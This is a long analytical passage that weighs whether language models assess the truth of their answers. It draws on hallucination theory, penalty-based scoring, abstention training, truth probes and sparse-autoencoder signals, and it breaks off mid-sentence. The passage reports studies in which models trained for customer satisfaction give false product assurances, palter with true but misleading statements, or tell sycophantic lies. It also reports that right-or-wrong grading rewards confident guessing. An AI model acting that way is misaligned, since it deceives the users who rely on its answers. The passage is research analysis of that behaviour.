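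Mácha accepts that "Paris" is both the most probable answer and the true one. He sets the example aside because the sentence appears word for word in the training text, and he is interested in what models produce beyond that text. His larger concession is that models represent simple propositions, although each one is spread over a vast number of vectors (the lists of numbers that the network works with). He also mentions studies that found patterns of internal activity associated with truth.

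That concession weakens the fourth step. If a model represents a proposition in a scattered form, Mácha needs to explain why that form cannot affect the answer. Interference between facts is not enough to explain this. People who learn a new phone number may have more trouble remembering their old one, but what they remember still determines which number they dial.

The talking calculator is a counterexample to the second step. Within its range, it produces only true statements about multiplication, yet it does not need a unit that represents "seven times eight is fifty-six" and marks it as true. Engineers did build the rules of arithmetic into its circuits, as Mácha might reply, but this means that truth can constrain an output without the device representing propositions as true. A language model has no comparable rules for the capitals of the world, so it may well be much less reliable.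 Mácha would still need to show that it is unreliable because it lacks units for propositions.

Mácha's conclusions about systems that check their answers conflict with his evidence. He says that adding a search engine does not solve the representation problem and is therefore ineffective against hallucination. But he earlier reports "major gains in factual accuracy" from methods that split a draft into simple claims, verify each one and keep only those with support. The written draft supplies much of what he says the network lacks, because software can test and replace a separate sentence such as "The capital of France is Lyon" without changing anything the model has stored about Russia.

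The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha criticises at length, suggests that fine-tuning often rewards true answers, and that even without it, predicting text as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Mácha answers that the most probable continuation can differ from the true one. The myth about the brain is an example, but this does not refute Chalmers, because keeping track of what is true could still help a model predict text from both a gossip forum and a neurology textbook.

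Chalmers also thinks the middle layers could represent propositions. Mácha objects that these layers form during post-training and therefore have the side effects of editing. But pretraining adjusts every layer, so problems caused by later edits are weak evidence of what the middle layers contained beforehand.

Mácha's last argument comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if most of them turn out true by our standards. Mácha claims that models fail this test because their false statements are so widespread. This is hard to believe about ordinary questions in 2026. Even if a model makes things up about obscure subjects, its many correct answers about familiar ones still count towards passing the test.

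The rest of Mácha's case is more relevant to Fisher's claim than to Mácha's own explanation of hallucination. A calculator can produce truths without representing propositions, but it is hard to see how anything could assess a proposition without something that stands for it. A scattered representation could stand for it, and so could a sentence in a draft. Anyone who claims that the bare loop assesses its answers should be able to point to one of these.

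### Four readings of "assess"

Much of the dispute over Fisher's claim comes from the word "assess", which people can reasonably use for at least four things:

1. An explicit check: before the user sees the answer, a separate step tests it, and the result can change what the user sees.
2. An internal signal: some activity in the network differs between true and false statements, and this difference helps determine which tokens come out.
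3. A reliable store: the answer comes from a body of information that is mostly true, such as what a model has retained from encyclopedias.
4. Selection in training: training has rewarded true answers more than false ones, so the model now tends to produce true ones.

The readings give different results for different questions. An easy question is "What is the capital of France?" For an obscure one, suppose a user asks who was mayor of a small French town in 1931, and the model answers "Henri Morel". Suppose also that the mayor's name appears only once in the training text, in a scanned local newspaper.

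If assessment means an explicit check, the bare loop assesses neither answer. A product with a search tool might check either, though it will have more trouble finding a page about the mayor. Researchers could test whether it did by replacing the page it finds with one that names a different mayor and seeing whether the answer changes. A log showing that the model opened the page isn't enough, because the model may have ignored what it found. Reasoning written out before an answer needs a similar test, since the model may write that it should reconsider and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

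"Paris" is a poor test case for an internal signal of truth. The answer is true, familiar and very common in the training text, so a signal for any of these properties would look like a signal for truth. Researchers need cases that have some of these properties but not others, such as the myth about the brain, which is common but false. They also need to change the signal and see whether the answer changes, to show that the signal affects it. For the mayor, a useful signal would mark "Henri Morel" as doubtful and make the model more likely to answer "I don't know". If the signal marks the name as doubtful but the model gives it anyway, the signal does not control the answer and should not count as assessment. Researchers have started to look for such signals with probes, small classifiers that read a property from the network's activity.

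A reliable store easily covers "Paris", but it probably does not cover "Henri Morel", because a single newspaper notice may leave too little trace in the weights. The model would then produce a name that resembles other French names of the period. Reynolds similarly describes invented citations as products of a genre. If the mayor really was called Henri Morel, the model was right by luck. The decisive experiment would be to train two models identically, except that the notice gives a different name in one model's training text, and then ask both the question. This would be extremely expensive with a large model, but researchers could do it with small ones.

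Selection in training also works better for the easy question. Almost anyone who rates a model's answers will notice that "Lyon" is wrong, but few will know the mayor, and those who don't may well prefer a confident name to an admission of ignorance. Selection could still help indirectly if it made the model cautious about obscure subjects in general.

*The Polite Liar* argues that human ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in training on these ratings pushes the weights toward true answers. This is too strong even for human ratings, because a rater who knows the capital of France will not find "Lyon" helpful. The claim is more plausible for the question about the mayor, where the rater can judge only fluency and tone. Gunkel and Coghlan's point about models fine-tuned for correctness, which Wyatt reports, also counts against the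 claim. Evidence on whether training selects for truth would have to come from the rewards that developers use, and from comparing models before and after training on them.

If a reliable store or selection in training counts as assessment, Fisher's claim fails for "Paris" but probably holds for "Henri Morel". The claim is then strongest on obscure questions, where users most need help because they are least able to spot a wrong answer.

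Both of those readings are too broad. A printed atlas is a reliable store, and a trainer could reward a parrot for saying "Paris" and never for saying "Lyon", but neither the atlas nor the parrot assesses anything. A good store and good training explain why an answer is likely to be true, which is enough to track truth in Reynolds's modest sense. Assessment seems to also require a process that bears on the particular claim and could have counted against it. An explicit check meets this requirement, and the right kind of internal signal would too.

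Routledge and Fisher can therefore both be right about "Paris". The answer can track truth, as he says, without anything having assessed it, as she says. They would conflict only if the tracking worked through an internal signal, and the compass gives no reason to think it does.

### How people answer from memory

The stricter use of "assess" again raises the problem of the geography teacher, who also answers "Paris" without looking anything up. If a reliable store of facts is not enough for the model to count as assessing truth, it should not be enough for her. She would also need some internal signal. Psychologists have found evidence of something like this signal in research on the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is somewhere in memory.

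In *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience*, Hart (1965) asked people general-knowledge questions. When they could not recall an answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognise it, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. They chose the correct answer more often when they had felt they would recognise it. So people can monitor their memories with some success, even when they cannot recall an answer.

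In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) studied how this feeling arises by giving people less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer to an arithmetic problem or work it out. People became more likely to choose recall for problems that were repeated. When the experimenters then presented familiar pairs of numbers with a different operation, so that the answer was new, people still tended to choose recall. Their quick judgment depended on how familiar the parts of the question were, not on whether they had the answer in memory.

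These experiments support only a weakened form of the internal-signal reading. The feeling affects what people do next, such as whether they keep searching their memories or start calculating. But it indicates whether they are likely to know an answer, not whether that answer is true. A teacher who had thoroughly learned that Lyon was the capital of France would feel just as sure. The experiments are also indirect evidence about easy questions. Hart studied answers that people failed to recall, and Reder and Ritter studied a choice between methods, so we can only infer that similar monitoring occurs when someone says "Paris" without hesitation.

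If this modest signal is enough to say that the teacher assessed her answer, a comparable signal in a model should be enough too, and Fisher's claim becomes a prediction that the bare loop has no such signal. If it is not enough, people answer most easy questions without assessing their answers. By Fisher's definition they are then bullshitting, unless she restricts the definition to machines, which she would need to justify.

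One possible reason is that people can correct themselves. If the teacher hears on the radio that the French government has moved to Lyon, she will give a different answer the next day, while a bare model needs new training or new information in its prompt. This makes her more trustworthy over time, but only because of what she does after learning of a change. Before the broadcast, she would have said "Paris" with as little thought as ever.

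## Whether training rewards true answers

If the French government moved to Lyon, a bare model would need new training before it answered "Lyon". Whether training favours true answers in general depends on how developers score the model, which differs between pretraining and post-training.

### What pretraining minimises

Engineers call the pretraining score the cross-entropy loss. It takes the probability that the model gave to each token in the training text, given the tokens before it, and averages the negative logarithms:

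L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and training adjusts the weights to make L smaller. A token adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true.

Suppose the words "The capital of France is" occur 100 times in the training text, followed by "Paris" 98 times and by "Lyon" twice, in a story or by mistake. A model that gives each city a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on the next word. If it gives "Paris" 0.98 and "Lyon" 0.02, the loss falls to 0.098, the lowest possible. Giving "Paris" a probability of 1 would make the loss infinite, because "Lyon" does occur. The best predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text, and its most likely answer is true because most writers get the capital right. If 98 of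 the 100 sentences had named Lyon, the model would minimise its loss by giving "Lyon" 0.98.

Suppose a single newspaper notice correctly gives the birthday of Henri Morel, the mayor, as 14 March. Before training on the notice, the model might assign that date a probability of 1/365, or about 0.003, and afterwards perhaps 0.01. If 1 January has a probability of 0.02, because clerks often enter it when they don't know the real date, the model's most likely answer is false, and sampling produces the true one about once in a hundred attempts. "I don't know" would be a better answer, but few texts continue "Henri Morel was born on" that way, so training makes that answer improbable too.

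In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, who report this exchange, prove that pretraining would lead to false answers even if every sentence in the training text were true. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. Their proof links generating valid statements to the apparently easier task of telling valid statements from errors:

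1. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E.
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are errors drawn at random.
3. Use the language model to sort the items. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, label the statement valid. Otherwise label it an error.
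4. Count the share of wrong labels, which is the misclassification rate.

The model's own error rate when it generates statements then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements really occur.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. If an error is above the threshold, the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If valid statements are below the threshold, the model gives them little probability. But when δ is small, the total probability the model gives to statements below the threshold must be about the same as in real text, and most of it must go to errors.

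In an invented example, a model has never seen the birthdays of 100 people. There are 100 true statements about their birthdays and 36,400 false ones. The model gives each of the 36,500 statements the same probability, which is just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The test therefore labels everything an error, and half the labels are wrong. Since nothing lies above the threshold, δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 100/36,400, or 99.7 per cent. Someone guessing one date out of 365 would also be wrong about 99.7 per cent of the time. For national capitals, almost all the labels would be correct, and the formula would allow an error rate of zero.

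A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because such a model has a large δ, but pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were not zero, one could reduce the loss by multiplying the probabilities above the threshold by some constant and rescaling the rest to fit. So a well-trained base model should be roughly calibrated in this weak sense. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

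*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that would never hallucinate because it uses a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, says hallucinations are not inevitable because language models can abstain when uncertain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, states that any language model "implicitly answers 'Is this response valid?'" for each candidate response. This does not contradict Fisher's claim, because the sorting takes place only in the proof, where a mathematician compares the probabilities with 1/|E|. The model does not make this comparison. In the birthday example, moreover, the implicit "answer" is the same for true and false statements.

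The proof raises a different problem for Fisher, because it doesn't depend on next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that their result covers any model fitted to the distribution of text. If they are right, "unconstrained next-word prediction" is an incidental feature of these systems. The errors would come from training a model to match that distribution, and a model that wrote whole paragraphs at once would have the same problem.

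### Facts that appear only once

The number of false answers to expect depends on how many facts the model has never seen. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton rate is then 20 per cent. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is roughly the chance that the next mention, in some new text, will concern a person whose birthday the model hasn't seen. The singleton rate matters here mostly as a measure of what is missing from the training text, since a model could in principle memorise every birthday it has read once.

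In the simplified setting that Kalai and colleagues study, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, with no pattern that would help predict it. A calibrated model's error rate is then at least the singleton rate, minus some corrections for chance, which are large when there are few training examples. If the singleton rate is 20 per cent, the error rate must be at least about 8 per cent with a million training examples and at least about 19 per cent with a billion. Capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

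References to books and articles fit this account badly. Few of them should be singletons, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other authors cite them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, including the five nonexistent papers that Hicks and his co-authors discuss. In Nature, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles much less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means that the count of singletons doesn't explain these hallucinations.

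They classify some letter-counting failures the same way. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells out the word in its written reasoning, counted reliably.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to output "I don't know" about Henri Morel's birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use discourage this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. Guessing a random date therefore scores better than admitting ignorance, though it earns only 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance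 may still score lower than a fair answer with a made-up detail.

They propose to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. The table gives the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, the figure in the Nature version.)

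| Chance of being correct | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold lets researchers test whether a model abstains more when the penalty for errors is larger. A model that did this well at every threshold would need something that varied with its chance of being right, which comes close to the internal-signal reading of "assess". Such a model might still rely on a crude cue, such as how obscure the person in the question is.

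To see how the rule would affect developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With ordinary questions, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

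The precaution also helped slightly when the researchers told the model in the question that errors carried no penalty. But they changed the precaution for that condition, so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The result therefore doesn't show that caution stops reducing accuracy once the rules are explicit.

Other critics doubt that companies would adopt such scoring. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that consumers want confident answers and that models need more computation to estimate their uncertainty. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports his warning that users might leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30 per cent of questions, though that figure is conjecture. He thinks the extra computation is worthwhile where errors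 are expensive. His objection concerns the remedy, and if users do prefer confident guesses, that is another reason to expect training on their ratings to encourage guessing.

A more serious gap in the argument is that a benchmark grades a finished model and doesn't itself adjust its weights. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and algorithms. This is believable, but they don't measure it. Experiments that use the grade as the reward in training provide better evidence.

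### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards. Both give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a false one. The first also gives −1 for an abstention, while the second gives 0, which makes it the scoring rule above with a threshold of 0.5.

Their training method has the model generate a group of responses to each question, then makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose the group for Henri Morel's birthday consists of one "I don't know" and one wrong date. Under the two-way reward, both score −1, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward, they score 0 and −1, so "I don't know" becomes more probable. If the group instead consists of "I don't know" and the correct date, the three-way scores are 0 and +1, so "I don't know" becomes less probable.

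The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions. The model had no access to documents. Abstentions make up the remainder after correct and false answers.

| Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

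Rewarding only correct answers increased their number, but it increased false answers by about twice as much and eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about guessing. When retrieved documents were available, however, the two-way reward slightly reduced false answers on CRAG, one of the four sets, from 43.5 to 39.5 per cent. The three-way reward reduced them to 19.4 per cent and raised the share of correct answers from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent.

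A model could lower its error rate just by declining more questions, so it matters which ones it declines. Wei and colleagues also tried an older method, which samples 256 answers to each training question and teaches the model to reply "I don't know" if none is correct. In the similar-sized model Qwen2.5-7B, without documents, this cut false answers from 61.4 to 11.3 per cent, but correct ones also fell, from 22.7 to 9.8 per cent. The three-way reward cut false answers almost as much, to 12.9 per cent, while correct ones fell only to 18.6 per cent. The model trained with that reward was evidently better at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

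On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the Llama model trained with the three-way reward and no documents answered 8.2 per cent of questions correctly and 16.0 per cent falsely. Under that reward, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Later work varied the reward for "I don't know", which in effect moves the threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

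Training in these experiments rewards true answers, or at least answers that match an answer key. A key compiled in 1985 would reward "Bonn" as the capital of Germany. This kind of selection is not assessment in the stricter sense, but a model that mostly abstains on questions it would have got wrong must be responding to some difference between the questions, perhaps something like the feeling of knowing that Hart found in people.

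### When people reward the answers

For many questions, developers have no answer key and rely on human ratings, often through a reward model, a second model trained to predict the ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism about guessing to this stage, arguing that if the ratings favour long and confident answers over accurate ones, training will push the model towards detailed fabrications. Kalai and colleagues, however, cite evidence that learning from human feedback has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both could well be true, because a rater may recognise a popular myth but not know when Henri Morel was born.

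In *Machine Bullshit*, the computer scientist Kaiqu Liang and his colleagues compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. Their Marketplace data set has 1,200 scenarios in which a customer at an online shop wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with an OLED display. The customer sees only the prices of three options, while the assistant also has a table of their features. The researchers varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't specify.

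After retraining, Llama-3-8B's false assurances that the product had the feature rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent of the cases in which the table showed that it did not. Where the table gave no information, unsupported assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. In one example, the table didn't specify the panel type of two televisions. The original model's answer stated this, but the retrained model's answer described the superior picture and deeper blacks that the sets could deliver. Ratings improved at the same time, with more than 80 per cent of responses receiving the top mark.

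The retrained models also more often misled people with literally true statements, which the paper calls paltering. Its frequency in the shop rose by 57.8 per cent, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. The paltering labels are less reliable than the counts of false assurances, because another language model assigned them. That model often agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges agreed only weakly with one another.

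*The Polite Liar* claims that training on human ratings does nothing to favour truth. That is close to correct in this shop, because the customer rated the assistant without seeing the table. But the models were small and trained for a single purpose, whereas a commercial chatbot goes through several kinds of post-training, some of which check its answers against known correct ones.

### What the Bullshit Index measures

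To quantify indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. The claim, y, is 1 if the model states that something is true and 0 if it states that it is false. The belief, p, comes from a separate multiple-choice question about the same matter, and is the probability the model gives to the first token of the answer "true". The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

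where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims across many statements.

Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the first and third are true, the correlation drops to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. If it always claims the opposite of what it believes, the correlation is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, which fits Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters.

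Training for customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. The association between the claims and the table of features also weakened, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

They also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to write out its reasoning before it replies. They used a different data set, of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, such as a car salesman or financial adviser with a flawed product to recommend. In GPT-4o-mini, the instruction increased the share of responses containing empty rhetoric by 20.9 percentage points and paltering by 11.5. It did not significantly change the Bullshit Index, which was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o without it. (The correlation printed beside the first of these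 is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52. It should presumably be −0.048.)

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an index so near its maximum has little room to rise. They also calculated these two values only from scenarios in which the truth was unfavourable to the product. A well-informed model's beliefs would hardly vary across those scenarios, so they couldn't correlate strongly with its claims. If an assistant disclosed the defect every time, its index couldn't be calculated at all, because the formula requires some claims of each kind. The shop comparison before and after training is more informative, since it includes products with and without the feature.

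The index assumes that the model has something like a belief and measures whether its claims follow that belief, while Fisher's definition concerns whether anything assessed the claim at all. The two can therefore disagree. When the bare loop produces "Paris", the model would very likely also give Paris a high probability on a multiple-choice question, so over many such questions the index would be low even though nothing had checked the answers. A system that checked every draft but ignored the results could have a high index.

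If the retrained assistant had already formed the measured beliefs when it praised the televisions, it disregarded its own assessment, and Fisher's description would be wrong for this case. But the researchers measured those beliefs by asking a separate multiple-choice question, and the model may have used the table only when that question called for it. A model that ignored the table while writing could make the same claims, and have the same Bullshit Index, as one that registered the missing feature but disregarded it.

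## Whether truth signals inside a model control its answers

To tell those two shop models apart, researchers would have to look at a model's internal activity while it writes about the televisions. Several groups have looked for signals of truth in that activity. Concluding from their results that models know when they are wrong would merge three claims that should be kept separate. The first is that researchers can tell from a model's activity whether a statement is true. The second is that the model itself uses the same information, and the third is that it does so before it produces an answer rather than afterwards.

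A signal inside a model could track truth without affecting the model's answers, as a speedometer registers a car's speed without changing it. If all of a model's truth signals are like this, the model does not assess its answers even on the internal-signal reading of "assess", which requires the signal to help determine which tokens the model produces.

### Training and testing a probe

As a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 entries. A probe takes one such list and outputs a probability that the sentence is true. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

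1. They collect statements and label them, for instance "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Lyon is the capital of France" as false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the list of numbers, h, at one layer.
3. They search for a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that make the following formula high for true statements and low for false ones: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
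4. They test the probe on statements that they left out of the training.

Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. Suppose h has only two entries, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is zero. A statement with activity (1.5, 0.5) scores 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. One with activity (0.2, 1.4) scores −1, which gives 0.27. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

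A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, called a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones. A probe cannot show that the model uses the signal it detects without an experiment that adds the signal, removes it or swaps it for another. In steering, for example, researchers add a multiple of the truth direction to h while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

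Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5, a perfect probe 1, and a probe that always scored the false statement higher 0.

### What the early probes found

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True". In 2023, Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Marks and Tegmark all reported that they could read truthfulness from a model's internal activity. Azaria and Mitchell claimed in their title that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". In early 2024, Duan, Yang and Tam found in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that the internal activity of LLaMA-family models differed between genuine and fabricated answers.

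Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such methods may find something other than truth. A probe only has to find some difference between the true and false statements in its training set. A probe that detected only familiar pairings, such as "Paris" with "capital of France", would do well on capitals but also mark "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. The two methods they tested failed to generalise.

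In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each of five kinds of statement: true by definition, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional (such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and also did well on the other four. This makes it less likely that the probes detect familiarity rather than truth, but does not rule it out, since a false sentence about triangles is probably also rarer than the true one.

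The same probes did barely better than chance on two further sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One set consisted of sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography in which the user claimed a relevant doctorate and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that answer as a lie. In the other set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements counted as the lies. A probe that detected only truth would get this set backwards and score near 0, while one that detected only what the user expected would score near 1. A score of about 0.55 suggests that the probes had not isolated either.

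When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a model contains truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. Researchers therefore need labelled examples of sycophancy to detect it reliably. A probe trained on capital cities could easily miss a model answering "Lyon" to please a user who insists on it.

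Post-training appears to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with probes trained on the factual kinds. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B one.

### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models contain more facts than they output. They gave three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, such as who married whom or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing.

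They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and counted how often each method ranked the correct one higher. One method used the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another used Kadavath's approach of asking the model whether the answer was right. The third was a probe trained on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers during its own training.

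One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma's figures for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
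| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Ranking answers by the probability of generating them gets three of the eight pairs right, asking the model gets five, and the probe gets all eight. The probe is much worse at judging answers one at a time, however, because all its scores are below 0.5, and using that as the cutoff for truth would label every answer false.

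Across the three models, the probe ranked answers 40 per cent better on average than the best other method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These cases are good evidence that information about truth can be present in a model without controlling its answer. Gemma generates "BMW" about three times in four, so whatever the probe detects does not prevent that answer.

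The timing may explain this. The probe works on activity that the model produces after processing the question and a proposed answer together. The signal might arise only once "Volvo Buses" is in the text, too late to help the model produce that answer. Gekhman and colleagues compare the result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People can fail to recall a name and still pick it out of a list, as Hart's participants often did.

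Engineers could use such a signal to choose among a model's answers. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32.0 per cent when they added the correct answer to samples that lacked it. They credit *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which had a probe choose among 30 candidates, with initial evidence for this approach. A product built this way would count as assessing its answers under Fisher's standard, because the probe tests each draft and the result determines what the user sees. But the developers would have added that step, just as they might add a search engine.

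### A signal for unfamiliar names

A signal that controls answers would have to act earlier, while the model is still processing the question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such a signal in a study of Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2 ("B" stands for billion weights).

They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known to a model if that model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

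Next they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes the activity at a layer as a combination of a few "latents" from a very large set. A latent often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For each of the four types of name, the researchers scored every latent by taking the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracting the share of known names that did. A latent that was active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.85. They chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types, which ruled out any that worked only for films. They picked a latent for known names in the same way.

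The resulting pair of latents is quite sensitive to small changes in a name. In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for known names activates on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the latent for unknown names activates on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

To find out whether the model uses these latents, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined some of them, and it declined almost all when the researchers added the direction for unknown names to its activity. Adding the direction for known names made it decline slightly less often, and in one case led it to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. The researchers also made it decline to answer about a famous player.

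These pushes were about twice as large as the activity they were changing, so they might have disrupted the model instead of operating a mechanism it normally uses. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write the direction for unknown names. The model then declined to answer far less often, so it must have been using that direction. The two larger models showed a similar pattern, but the effects were weaker.

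They also found that the signal acts partly through attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another. Certain heads fetch a fact associated with a name, such as a player's birthplace, and carry it to the position where the answer will appear. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the direction for unknown names reduced this attention even when the name was known. The signal therefore affects both whether the model retrieves a fact and whether it declines to answer, and both happen before the first word of the answer.

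Other researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the latents also worked in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining had already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training linked it to declining to answer.

### Declining by default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They traced which features (patterns of activity linked to a concept) contributed to the first word of a reply. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise, it apologised and declined. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". Their account of the difference goes roughly as follows:

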